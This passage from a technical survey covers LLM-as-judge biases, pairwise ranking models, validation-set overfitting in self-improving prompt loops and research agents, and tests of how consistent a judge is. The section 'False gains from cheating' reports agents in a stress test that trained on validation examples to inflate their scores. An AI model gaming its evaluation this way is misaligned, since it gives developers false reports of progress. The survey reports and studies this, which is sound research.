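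An LLM judge can prefer system X to Y on two thirds of the tasks, Y to Z on two thirds, and Z to X on two thirds, without contradicting itself on any single task. Its overall preferences then form a cycle. Judges can also produce cycles within one task, and Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo did so more often when the outputs were close in quality.

Ranking candidates by their average correctness on the same tasks can't produce a cycle, because each candidate has a single number. But a loop that replaces its incumbent whenever the judge prefers a new candidate can return to one it already replaced. Starting from Z in this example, it would accept Y, then X, then Z again, and record an improvement at every step.

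A candidate that beats every other candidate head to head is a Condorcet winner. When there is none, Wu and colleagues keep the candidate that beats the most others, called a Copeland winner, and break ties by average win rate. In the cycle above, each candidate beats one opponent and has the same average win rate, so the verdicts give no basis for a choice.

These rules ignore margins, which can matter a lot. Suppose X beats each of its three rivals 51% to 49%, and one of those rivals, Y, beats the other two 90% to 10%. X is the Condorcet winner, but its average win rate is 51%, while Y's is about 76%. If the judge even slightly favours X's style, Y is probably the safer choice.

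No deterministic voting rule removes this tension. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) treat each task as a voter and apply voting theory. Two reasonable demands are that a method always pick the Condorcet winner if one exists, and that a candidate who wins on two separate sets of tasks also win on the combined set. A known theorem shows that no deterministic voting rule can meet both. Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which meets both by choosing at random when the preferences form a cycle. The conflict disappears when each task is marked only right or wrong, because one candidate's lead over another on discordant tasks, as a share of all tasks, equals the difference between their averages, so the candidate with the best average beats each of the others head to head.

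The usual way to turn pairwise verdicts into a single scale is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each candidate i a score uᵢ and assumes that

probability that i beats j = e^uᵢ / (e^uᵢ + e^uⱼ)

A program then finds the scores that make the observed verdicts most likely. If X beats Y at odds of 2 to 1 and Y beats Z at the same odds, the model predicts that X beats Z at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. Each comparison therefore helps estimate every candidate's score, so the developer does not need to judge all pairs equally often. However, the model assumes there are no cycles, so it gives all three candidates in the three-way cycle the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

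Elo ratings use the same kind of formula. Lanctot and colleagues show that near-copies of one candidate can distort these ratings. In their example, candidate A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time. An automated loop that keeps making small edits to its leading candidate also fills the pool with near-copies.

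### Comparing everyone with one fixed system

Judging every pair takes many more comparisons as the number of candidates grows, so many benchmarks compare each candidate with one fixed system, called an anchor or baseline. A loop that compares every candidate with its incumbent does the same. In the three-way cycle, the ranking depends on the anchor. X beats Y directly, but with Z as the anchor, Y ranks above X because Y beats Z two thirds of the time and X beats Z only one third of the time.

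Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested this with 20 models and the instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against one fixed model, the anchor. They used each model in turn as the anchor, and only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings. When the judge was shown each pair of answers in both orders, there were no full cycles between models (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so milder inconsistencies were enough to change the rankings. For example, GPT-4 Turbo was level with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If the judge's preferences were consistent, GPT-4 Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

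An anchor can also waste comparisons. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as anchors on the 750 prompts of another benchmark, Arena-Hard v2.0. The strongest model, o3, beat all 21 others on about 500 prompts, so those prompts showed almost nothing about how the 21 compared with each other. Very weak anchors had the same problem because nearly every model beat them.

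A prompt is informative for two candidates if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as anchor and 61% with the mid-ranked o3 Mini. Suppose one of two candidates does better on 55% of the informative prompts. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference needs 617 informative prompts. That requires about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 or about 1,010 with o3 Mini, and the benchmark has fewer than either number.

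The choice of anchor also affected the final rankings. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the rank correlation with a ranking based on all pairs was 0.96 for the best anchor and 0.82 for o3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise using a middling anchor only when a full ranking is needed, comparing all pairs when there are three models or fewer, and using a natural baseline where one exists. An incumbent is a natural baseline for deciding whether to replace it, but a weaker basis for choosing among several candidate replacements. A developer can make that choice by having the judge compare the two leading candidates directly.

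### Separating quality from bias

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that a judge's comparisons alone are not enough to correct its bias. Many methods try to correct it by adding a term for length or formatting to the Bradley–Terry model. Let θ be an answer's quality, x its wordiness and c how much the judge favors wordiness. The verdicts depend only on the apparent quality, θ + cx. If we raise each answer's θ by δx and lower c by δ, every answer's apparent quality stays the same, so the predicted verdicts don't change.

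If B writes more than A and the judge prefers B, either B is better or the judge likes long answers. Both explanations fit the verdicts equally well, and collecting more comparisons doesn't show which is right. Across 48 sets of real verdicts, changing the judge's assumed preference for long answers did not change how well the model fitted the verdicts, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

A correction therefore has to assume something, usually that quality and length are unrelated. If they are related, the correction removes real differences in quality along with the bias. On a set of machine-written summaries where people rated longer ones higher, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

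One remedy is to have the judge compare a short and a long version of the same content. Their quality is the same by construction, so any preference between them must come from length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that such pairs made the bias measurable, and that using more of them improved the measurement. Correct labels can also supply the missing information.

They also measured how much this bias matters for different judges. They built sets of 30 factual answers, scored each answer's quality as its true statements minus its false ones, and padded some with authoritative-sounding phrases that added no content. They then ranked the answers by a judge's verdicts and checked how many of the five best were ranked at the top. Llama 3.1 8B found half of them and GPT-4o mini 56%. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 found all five, though the last two judged only one set each. For strong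 judges, this bias may be too small to matter when quality differs clearly. The test doesn't cover candidates that differ by a few points of accuracy, or other kinds of bias.

Combining judges doesn't avoid the problem. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model to estimate, without labels, how sharply each judge distinguishes between candidates. The paper warns that this measures sharpness relative to the learned ranking, not correctness. Judges that share a bias could look sharp only because they agree.

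### When scores from judges alone are enough

Imperfect judges do reveal the true ranking in one important case. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that score each answer alone, with no answer key. It describes a judge by its error rates, meaning how often the judge gives each score to answers with a given true score. The paper's main assumption, constancy, is that these rates are the same for every candidate.

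With two levels, such as pass and fail, a judge ranks candidates correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them and it passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a judge passes 85% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones. A candidate that is right on a share p of tasks then passes on 0.15 + 0.7p of them. If A is right on 60% and B on 55%, their judged pass rates are 57% and 53.5%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, as in the two-candidate model without a lean, but the order is correct. The developer can rely on this order without knowing the exact error rates.

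If a judge treats its own answers differently but judges everyone else's by the same standard, the ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four candidates. A judge that favors one candidate no longer applies the same standard. If it passes 23% of B's wrong answers instead of 15%, B moves ahead.

With three or more levels, constancy no longer guarantees the right order, even with unlimited tasks and any number of judges. For example, suppose a judge scores two candidates from 1 to 3, and the developer doesn't know whether the judge is accurate or harsh. A harsh judge would give a 1 to a third of the answers that deserve a 2.

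| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores of 1, 2 and 3 | 40%, 20%, 40% | 32%, 40%, 28% |
| True average if the judge is accurate | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| True average if the judge is harsh | 2.10 | 2.16 |

X is better if the judge is accurate and Y is better if the judge is harsh, even though a harsh judge would treat both candidates alike. Correcting for harshness helps Y more because more of its answers deserve a 2. Pass-or-fail questions have no middle level for the judge to misplace, which gives developers a reason to prefer them to rating scales, although they also discard differences in quality that developers may care about.

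Many rankings hold up in practice because the candidates' scores are far apart. Vossler and colleagues tested how much their estimated rankings changed when they let the judge's error rates vary between candidates. On three of five benchmarks the rankings hardly changed, with correlations above 0.95. Under the largest variation they allowed, the correlation fell to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro and 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The candidates' scores on Omni-MATH were close together, as they often are when a developer compares versions of one system.

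Standard confidence intervals don't capture this danger, because they measure only the noise from a limited number of tasks. On MMLU-Pro, where an answer key supplied the true ranking of 19 models, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained a model's true rank only 47% of the time. Intervals that also allowed for unknown judge errors contained it every time. On Omni-MATH the figures were 37% and 74%. Allowing for judge error changed the estimated rankings much less, so it mainly corrected the overconfidence and did little to improve the choice of winner.

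## Experiments on choosing by validation score

If the theory of validation scores is right, a loop that selects on a few tasks will show large gains on those tasks and smaller gains on new ones. Hu and Tang tested this with language models that rewrite their own instructions, scoring the results on 600 questions held out from selection.

### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

The models were two small versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model rewrote the instruction four ways, and the loop kept the best rewrite if it passed an acceptance rule. The three tasks were classifying questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC, 50 types), classifying bank customers' requests (Banking77, 77 types), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K).

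Hu and Tang wrote down their design and hypotheses before the first run. They tested four pairings of model and task under nine conditions, with eight random seeds per condition, for a total of 288 runs. Each condition combined an acceptance rule with a number of selection tasks. The failures that the model read before rewriting came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved the measurement without giving the model extra information.

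The table shows the results for greedy acceptance, which accepts any measured gain above zero. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 tasks | Same, 256 tasks | Real gain, 16 tasks | Real gain, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
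| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Banking77 is the clearest example. With 16 tasks, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

The larger set led to better instructions only on TREC, where it won in 15 of 16 paired runs. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2. The likely reason is the supply of good candidates, since a larger set helps a developer find a better instruction only if someone has written one. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out questions. On TREC, at least three quarters of the first rewrites beat the starting instruction. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites beat the incumbent, depending on the model and task.

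GSM8K was also noisier. The models used no deliberate randomness, but the way a server batches requests can change a long answer. Between runs, the same starting instruction gave different results on up to 9.8% of the held-out problems, and its accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. A developer who compares two prompts in separate sessions could mistake this variation for an improvement.

The formula for the winner's curse gave predictions that were close on average. Hu and Tang applied it to the 72 changes that greedy loops accepted in the first round, before any tasks were reused. With 16 tasks, these changes looked 9.1 points better than they were, and the formula predicted 9.0. With 64 tasks, they looked 3.2 points better, and the formula predicted 3.8. Predictions for individual settings could be off by several points. On Banking77, for example, the formula predicted 7.0 points and the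 actual figure was 12.9.

With 16 tasks, validation scores overstated later changes by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 points implied by the formula for new tasks. Lock-in would produce this pattern. Hu and Tang also ran loops that drew 64 new TREC tasks in every round. Over three runs, these loops accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 for the loops that reused tasks, and ended with a gain of 14.4 points, compared with 21.3. This fits the idea that reuse protects a loop from harmful changes, but three runs are few, and the loops with new tasks also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

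### Stricter rules for accepting a change

With 16 tasks, greedy loops accepted 69 changes in total, and 19 of them lowered held-out accuracy. An obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence. Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules:

- a significance test at the 5% level, which counts only discordant tasks;
- select-then-confirm, which picks the winner on half of the tasks and requires it to beat the incumbent on the other half as well;
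- a calibrated threshold, which uses a pilot study to estimate how harmful rewrites usually are and how much they vary.

None of the alternative rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 tasks, the significance test accepted only three changes in 32 runs, so it missed 7.4 points of gain on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below greedy on average, which is within the noise. The calibrated threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 0.1, so any benefit is probably very small.

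The rules did help with single decisions on new tasks. At 16 tasks, greedy decisions lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while calibrated decisions raised it by 0.28. The calibrated rule did better mostly because it accepted fewer changes, 8% against 44% for greedy, and more than half of those it accepted were still harmful. In a loop that reuses its tasks, lock-in may already reduce the number of changes accepted, and rejecting early rewrites loses much of the gain when the first few deliver it.

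Hu and Tang also tested single decisions with the rule from PACE, another 2026 method for self-improving agents. Under this rule, the loop bets half of an imaginary bankroll on the candidate at each discordant task and accepts the candidate once the bankroll has grown twentyfold. That takes at least eight more wins than losses, which is rare with only 16 tasks. The rule gained 0.02 points per decision with 16 tasks. With 128 tasks, it gained 0.43 and greedy gained 0.50.

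Hu and Tang report that PACE's experiments showed greedy loops getting worse when no real improvements are available. They saw the same thing in three exploratory runs on Banking77, which lost 5.4 points on average, but their eight preregistered runs lost only 0.6. At least the size of the exploratory loss was therefore probably due to chance.

### Two prompt optimizers

Developers are more likely to use an existing optimizer than to write a loop like this. Hu and Tang tested two optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2, with newer Qwen models and five random seeds. GEPA reads failures and writes new instructions throughout the run, then returns whichever scored best on validation. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed pool of instructions, then searches among them.

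| Optimizer and task | Validation tasks | Gain in validation score | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

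The GEPA rows compare runs with the same budget of 2,250 evaluations. With 16 tasks, GEPA's validation scores were far too high, but its real gains were no worse than with 256. This is because testing each program on 256 tasks uses more of the budget, so those runs had only 9 programs to choose from, while the runs with 16 tasks had 91. The formulas for choosing among several candidates predict this kind of trade-off between the number of candidates and the reliability of their scores.

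MIPROv2 had nearly the same pool of instructions whichever validation set it used, so adding tasks did not leave it with fewer candidates. On TREC, the larger set increased the real gain in all five runs, by 5.6 points on average. In three of the ten runs with 16 tasks, six to nine candidates tied for first place, and MIPROv2 kept the first of them, which was the starting program.

Choosing by validation score is riskier when a system is already good, because there are fewer real improvements left to find and luck affects the scores just as much. When GEPA started from its own best program, its validation scores with 16 tasks showed a gain of 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. Hu and Tang found a similar gap when a newer model refined a competent TREC instruction in the simple loop. With 16 tasks, the reported gain was 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy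 fell by 1.5 points. With 256 tasks, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the real gain was 4.6. They added half of those runs after seeing the first results, so the exact figures are exploratory.

### Checking the reported gain

A check that Hu and Tang call an audit fixes much of the reporting problem. The developer sets aside 64 tasks, never uses them for selection, and at the end scores only the starting version and the current one on them. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 tasks uses on its candidates.

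Across 151 runs with 16 selection tasks, the gains the loops reported were too high by 10.8 points on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the root-mean-square error to 5.7 points, or to 4.4 with 128 audit tasks. Even 4.4 points is large compared with the average real gain of 6.2, and Hu and Tang estimate that it takes a few hundred tasks to resolve a gain of a few points.

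They also tried correcting the reports without any new evaluations, by shrinking each winner's lead according to the noise in the loop's records. This nearly removed the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. The correction subtracted too much on TREC, where the early gains were real, and too little on the other two tasks. It can't account for luck that all the candidates share.

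SIREN, a 2026 method that Hu and Tang discuss, also uses held-out data to correct the score reported after a search that reuses its benchmark. Auditing once at the end improves the estimate of the winner's quality but not the choice of winner.

Even a real gain does not show that the search was worth running. Hu and Tang cite a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, who found that evolved harnesses did not consistently beat an agent that used the same budget for more computation per task.

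### Research agents with unreliable scores

Automated research agents also choose by validation score, but their candidates are larger. On MLE-bench, a benchmark of past Kaggle competitions, an agent writes and trains many machine learning models and submits one. Toledo and colleagues found in 2025 that submitting the model with the best test score, instead of the best validation score, would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Agents can't do this in practice because test scores are hidden from them. The comparison also overstates what better selection could achieve, because the best test score partly reflects luck on the test set.

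*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and examines where the loss comes from. In earlier systems, agents split the data themselves, often differently for each candidate, and reported their own scores. A weak model could win because its split was easy, or because the scoring code had a bug.

Before the AIRA2 agent starts its search, the system divides the labelled data once, at random. The agent trains on 80% of it. A separate program scores every candidate on another 10%, whose labels are hidden from the agent, and returns only the score. Scores on the last 10%, which plays no part in the search, determine which candidate is submitted.

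They then removed this scoring system and let agents report their own scores, as before. The table shows the average percentile on the human leaderboards of 30 competitions.

| Search time | Fixed, hidden scoring | Self-reported scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 |

Under self-reported scoring, two more days of search brought nothing. (The text of the paper gives slightly smaller benefits from fixed scoring than this table implies, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72.)

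Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that noise in the scoring caused such plateaus, whereas earlier work had blamed agents for overfitting their models to the validation data. If agents were overfitting to the 10% that guided the search, choosing the final model on that same 10% should do clearly worse than choosing it on the untouched 10%. The two methods did almost equally well, and test performance kept rising under both. The gap between the chosen model and the one with the best test score also shrank to about 4 percentile points.

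This is good evidence against overfitting in these runs, but weaker evidence about which repair mattered, because the comparison changed the splits, the hiding of labels and the scoring program at once. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could still appear with more computing power.

### Loops that hardly overfit

Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting in ordinary research loops. Their agents spent up to several hundred rounds improving models on eight datasets, including image classification, language modelling and census data. The agents saw an exact validation score after each attempt, and validation and held-out performance stayed close on all eight datasets. Replacing the score with one-bit feedback did not worsen results on any of them. This suggests the improvements were large enough to recognize without a precise score.

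*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested six research agents, all running on GPT-5.4, on 18 machine learning problems, with three runs of 100 steps each. The benchmark's own software ran every experiment, chose the version with the best validation score and tested it once. On a scale where 1 is the whole range of the metric, the agents' average test improvement was between 0.13 and 0.19, and the average gap between validation and test improvement was between 0.025 and 0.045.

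So the gap was roughly an eighth to a third of the improvement. Most of the progress was real, but the gap is not negligible, and Zou and colleagues do not claim that their agents overfit little. The measure has two weaknesses as evidence about overfitting. It ignores direction, so a test result that beats validation counts the same as one that falls short. It also counts any result below the baseline as zero improvement, which hides how much a bad choice lost.

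The simplest agent in that study was a greedy hill-climber, which keeps a change only if the validation score goes up. It averaged 0.192, almost the same as the most complex agent, which came second of seven with 0.193. That agrees with Hu and Tang's finding that greedy acceptance is hard to beat. But the greedy agent did badly on problems where few changes help, ranking sixth. The best average, 0.208, came from an agent that starts greedily and branches out from several earlier candidates when progress stops.

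The most important difference between these loops and the ones that misled their developers is the size of the validation set. Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 validation examples, while Hu and Tang's worst results came from 16. If two versions differ on a tenth of examples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 8 points with 16 examples and less than half a point with 5,000.

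The scoring procedure also matters. In both studies with small gaps, software outside the agent's control scored every candidate on the same data. AIRA2's agents improved steadily under those conditions and stopped improving without them. The last difference is whether the agent could see the validation examples. Bertran and colleagues withheld them from their agents, and the results changed completely when the agents were given access.

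### False gains from cheating

Bertran and colleagues' overfitted models came from a stress test in which the agents could read the validation data. For several datasets, the researchers also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, which made memorizing more rewarding. The agents fine-tuned their models on validation examples or mixed them into the training data. Validation performance then kept rising while held-out performance stalled or fell.

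A larger validation set reduces the winner's curse, but an agent that trains on the answers can raise its score on a set of any size.

Bertran and colleagues' rebuilding test can detect such cheating. If a model rebuilt from a description of at most 128 tokens does more than 5% worse than the original on the validation set, the original's gain is suspect. The test flagged all 38 of the overfitted models and 6 of the other 64. It suits trained models whose recipe is short, though each check requires a full training run. It would be less informative for a long prompt or harness, which may depend on details that a short description leaves out.

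An agent can produce a false gain by accident. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe bugs in agents' own scoring code that gave a perfect validation score whatever the data. In a loop that keeps the candidate with the best score so far, one such bug ends all progress, because no later candidate can beat a perfect score. Developers have good reason to inspect any sudden jump in score before accepting it.

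Keeping the scoring code and labels out of the agent's reach prevents the simplest forms of both problems. It doesn't help when bad work passes the tests, as happened with many of the code changes that METR's maintainers rejected.

### The choice of metric

Even an unbiased and precise score can lead to choosing the wrong system if it measures the wrong thing. At 24 hours on MLE-bench, the version of AIRA2 with a stronger underlying model reached an average percentile of 81.5, compared with 72.7 for CobraAgent. But CobraAgent won a medal in 78.9% of runs, compared with 72.2% for AIRA2, while AIRA2 won gold in 41.1% and CobraAgent in 16.7%. The difference in overall medals is within the noise, but the general pattern is not. CobraAgent reliably did well enough for bronze, while AIRA2 more often came near the top.

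Zou and colleagues' results contain a similar reversal. The agent AIDE made larger average improvements than OpenEvolve (0.178 against 0.151), but OpenEvolve won more of its head-to-head comparisons (52.8% against 49.4%). A developer who wants the largest total improvement would choose AIDE, while one who wants the system most likely to win on the next problem would choose OpenEvolve.

Validation loss is a riskier substitute. It measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text, and developers can get it during fine-tuning with little extra work, whereas running an agent on real tasks takes time. For an agent, the held-out text usually consists of demonstrations by a stronger model, the teacher. A low loss then means that the fine-tuned model, the student, would probably take the same next step as the teacher in situations the teacher reached. But in use, the student faces situations created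 by its own actions, often after a mistake.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) first trained students on complete teacher demonstrations. It then let a student begin tasks, had the teacher take over for a few steps from the point the student had reached, and trained on those steps as well. On 70 command-line tasks, a student trained on 760 demonstrations and 760 three-step takeovers scored 5.4 points higher (95% interval 0.4 to 10.4) than the best student trained on demonstrations alone. Some of the demonstration-only students were trained on as many as 15,209 demonstrations.

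The experiment compared training data rather than ways of choosing a checkpoint, so it is only indirect evidence about validation loss. But if a model's ability to recover from its own mistakes affects task success that much, a loss computed on teacher demonstrations will miss part of the difference between two checkpoints. A developer who can run the tasks should choose by task success and use the loss, at most, to discard clearly bad checkpoints.

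### Smaller task sets and repeated runs

Running agents on real tasks is expensive, so developers look for a small set of tasks that leads to the same conclusions as a large one. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It cuts OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, from 295 tasks to 50.

Their program searched for a subset on which nine known agents showed the same pattern of successes and failures as on the full benchmark. Such a search can find a subset that fits the nine agents by luck, so the researchers repeated it nine times, leaving out one agent each time, and checked how well the subset predicted the missing agent's full score. They chose the smallest subset size at which the ranking of the agents was well preserved, and required the sizes one task smaller and one task larger to pass too.

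With the 50 tasks chosen by the search, the predicted score was off by 2.2 points on average, compared with 4.0 for random subsets that sampled across levels of difficulty. The 2.2 figure is probably lucky, because the error was 4.4 points with 49 tasks and 4.2 with 51, and one task more or less should hardly matter. Around 4 points is a safer expectation for a new agent. The researchers had also used these leave-one-out tests to choose their search method, which makes the errors look a little smaller than they would on untried agents.

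An error of that size is acceptable for separating strong agents from weak ones, but too large for choosing between close competitors. On the 50 tasks, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort scored 90.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 87.6%, a difference of less than two tasks. A developer choosing between agents this close may do better to compare something easier to measure, such as cost. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the best score on these tasks at $0.11 per task, while Astra at low effort cost $0.71.

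Aggarwal and colleagues also ran Astra five times on the 50 tasks. It got the same score every time on 48 of them. Its scores on the other two varied, so four runs scored 91.6% overall and the fifth scored 87.6%. That is high consistency for an agent, but if they had run Astra only once and got the lower score, it would have been level with Opus.

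## Tests of whether a judge repeats its own verdicts

Without an answer key, a developer can still check whether a judge's verdicts contradict each other, though not whether they are right. Four common tests are to ask the judge the same question again, swap the order of the two outputs, have it compare an output with an exact copy, and look for cycles in its preferences among three or more outputs.

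### Asking again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. Both answers in a pair were good, which makes this a hard test. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, averaged 13.6% but varied widely by question. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%.

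Lowering the temperature (the setting that controls a model's randomness) to zero cut the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to variation in how servers process requests. Position bias is another possible cause, because the experiment shuffled the order of the answers between trials. A judge with no randomness that always picked the first answer would still flip about half the time, and one question had a 50% flip rate at temperature zero.

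Repeating the same prompt also can't show whether a judge's verdict depends on the prompt's wording. When Yagubyan switched to a second prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

### Swapping the order

A judge can agree with itself across repeated runs and still be heavily influenced by which option comes first. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, used an LLM judge to compare human and AI edits. With the order fixed, repeated runs agreed 83–87% of the time. But the human edit won 55.6% of comparisons when it came first and only 20.2% when it came second. A developer could have concluded that people were slightly ahead or far behind, depending on which order they chose.

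*LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot responses, swapped the order of the responses shown to eight judges. On average, 31.4% of verdicts did not reverse as they should have. The rate for the most consistent judge was 24.4%.

Judges tend to change their verdicts more often on harder comparisons. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder benchmark where one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 4% on both benchmarks, so a developer can avoid most of this error by using a strong judge.

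### Comparing an output with its copy

When two outputs are identical, the only right verdict is a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls any other verdict "dark current", after the signal a light sensor produces in complete darkness. The study used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that labels one answer to each question as preferred. Two open Qwen models compared each preferred answer with an identical copy and with a rejected answer of similar length, under both a neutral prompt and a stricter one that made ties more likely.

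Neither judge picked a side in any copy comparison, though with 102 comparisons per judge and prompt, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.9%. The same judges found the preferred answer 82% and 87% of the time under the neutral prompt, but 59% and 79% of the time under the strict one. A judge that always declared a tie would also pass the copy test, even though it would be useless for choosing between systems.

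The copy test is also easy to pass because a model can recognize identical text. In a smaller experiment, Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of answers that had different wording but met the same requirements. Llama 3.1 8B had given a tie on all 40 exact copies of ordinary text. On these 60 pairs it never gave a tie, and on 58 it picked the answer in the same position in both orders.

Judges did better when comparing programs with the same behaviour. Three newer models each judged 96 pairs of programs that were written differently but gave the same output on every permitted input. All three declared a tie on every pair, in both orders. The programs were short and simple, so this doesn't show that the judges would recognize equal quality in longer work.

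A developer can apply the same idea to whole systems by entering a second run of the incumbent as a new candidate. The outputs will differ, but neither run is better on average, so any lead beyond chance is bias. This check would be useful for a loop that always shows the candidate first and accepts any score above zero.

### Looking for cycles

A cycle among outputs for one task is a contradiction, unlike a cycle across many tasks. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (AAAI, 2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare every pair among ten answers that Llama 3 70B had written to the same problem. At least one cycle appeared on 64% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 38% of the maths problems in MATH.

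These figures are less alarming than they look, because ten answers contain 120 groups of three, any of which could form a cycle. If 1% of groups formed cycles, independently of one another, about 70% of problems would contain at least one cycle.

*TrustJudge* (2025) also counts contradictions that involve ties, such as a judge that ties X with Y and Y with Z but prefers X to Z. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a judge that detects only differences above a certain size can miss two small differences and still detect their sum.

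### SAGE

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, combined the order and cycle tests in a suite called SAGE. It has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. SAGE then computes two measures:

- instability, the share of pairs on which swapping the order doesn't produce the opposite verdict (or the same tie);
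- violations, the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

The six answers in the easy set come from six models of very different ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers in the hard set, so they are much closer in quality.

| Judge | Instability, easy | Instability, hard | Violations, easy | Violations, hard |
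|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14% | 44% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 50% | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| People | 15% | 33% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

Across the 13 models tested, both measures rose by roughly 200% from the easy set to the hard one. A judge that tossed a coin would have an instability of 50%, so on close answers some of these judges repeated their verdicts no more often than chance. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

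Order effects explain most of the violations. Each unstable pair forces at least one change, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25% instability accounts for 3.75 of its 4.1 violations on the hard set. For every model in the study, order effects account for close to 90% of violations or more. The cycles that remain add few violations, although an unstable pair can hide a cycle because the pair fits a ranking in either direction.

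The human figures come from 20 graduate students who judged a sample of 50 questions. Feng, Wang and colleagues conclude that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the human figures include disagreement between people, whereas each model's figures measure how often it contradicts itself. Still, the results show that one person's preference between two close answers is weak evidence about which is better.

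### Why close candidates matter

The hard set resembles the later rounds of an optimization loop, when most candidates are edits of a version that already works. Even systems that differ clearly overall can produce equally good results on most tasks, as A and B do on 75% of tasks in the running example. Many of the pairs a judge compares are therefore close.

Random errors on such pairs do limited harm, because choosing the slightly worse of two similar candidates loses little. Bias is more serious because position and style determine more of the judge's verdicts as real differences shrink, and a loop that accepts many small changes can drift steadily towards whatever its biases favour.

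### What the remedies repair

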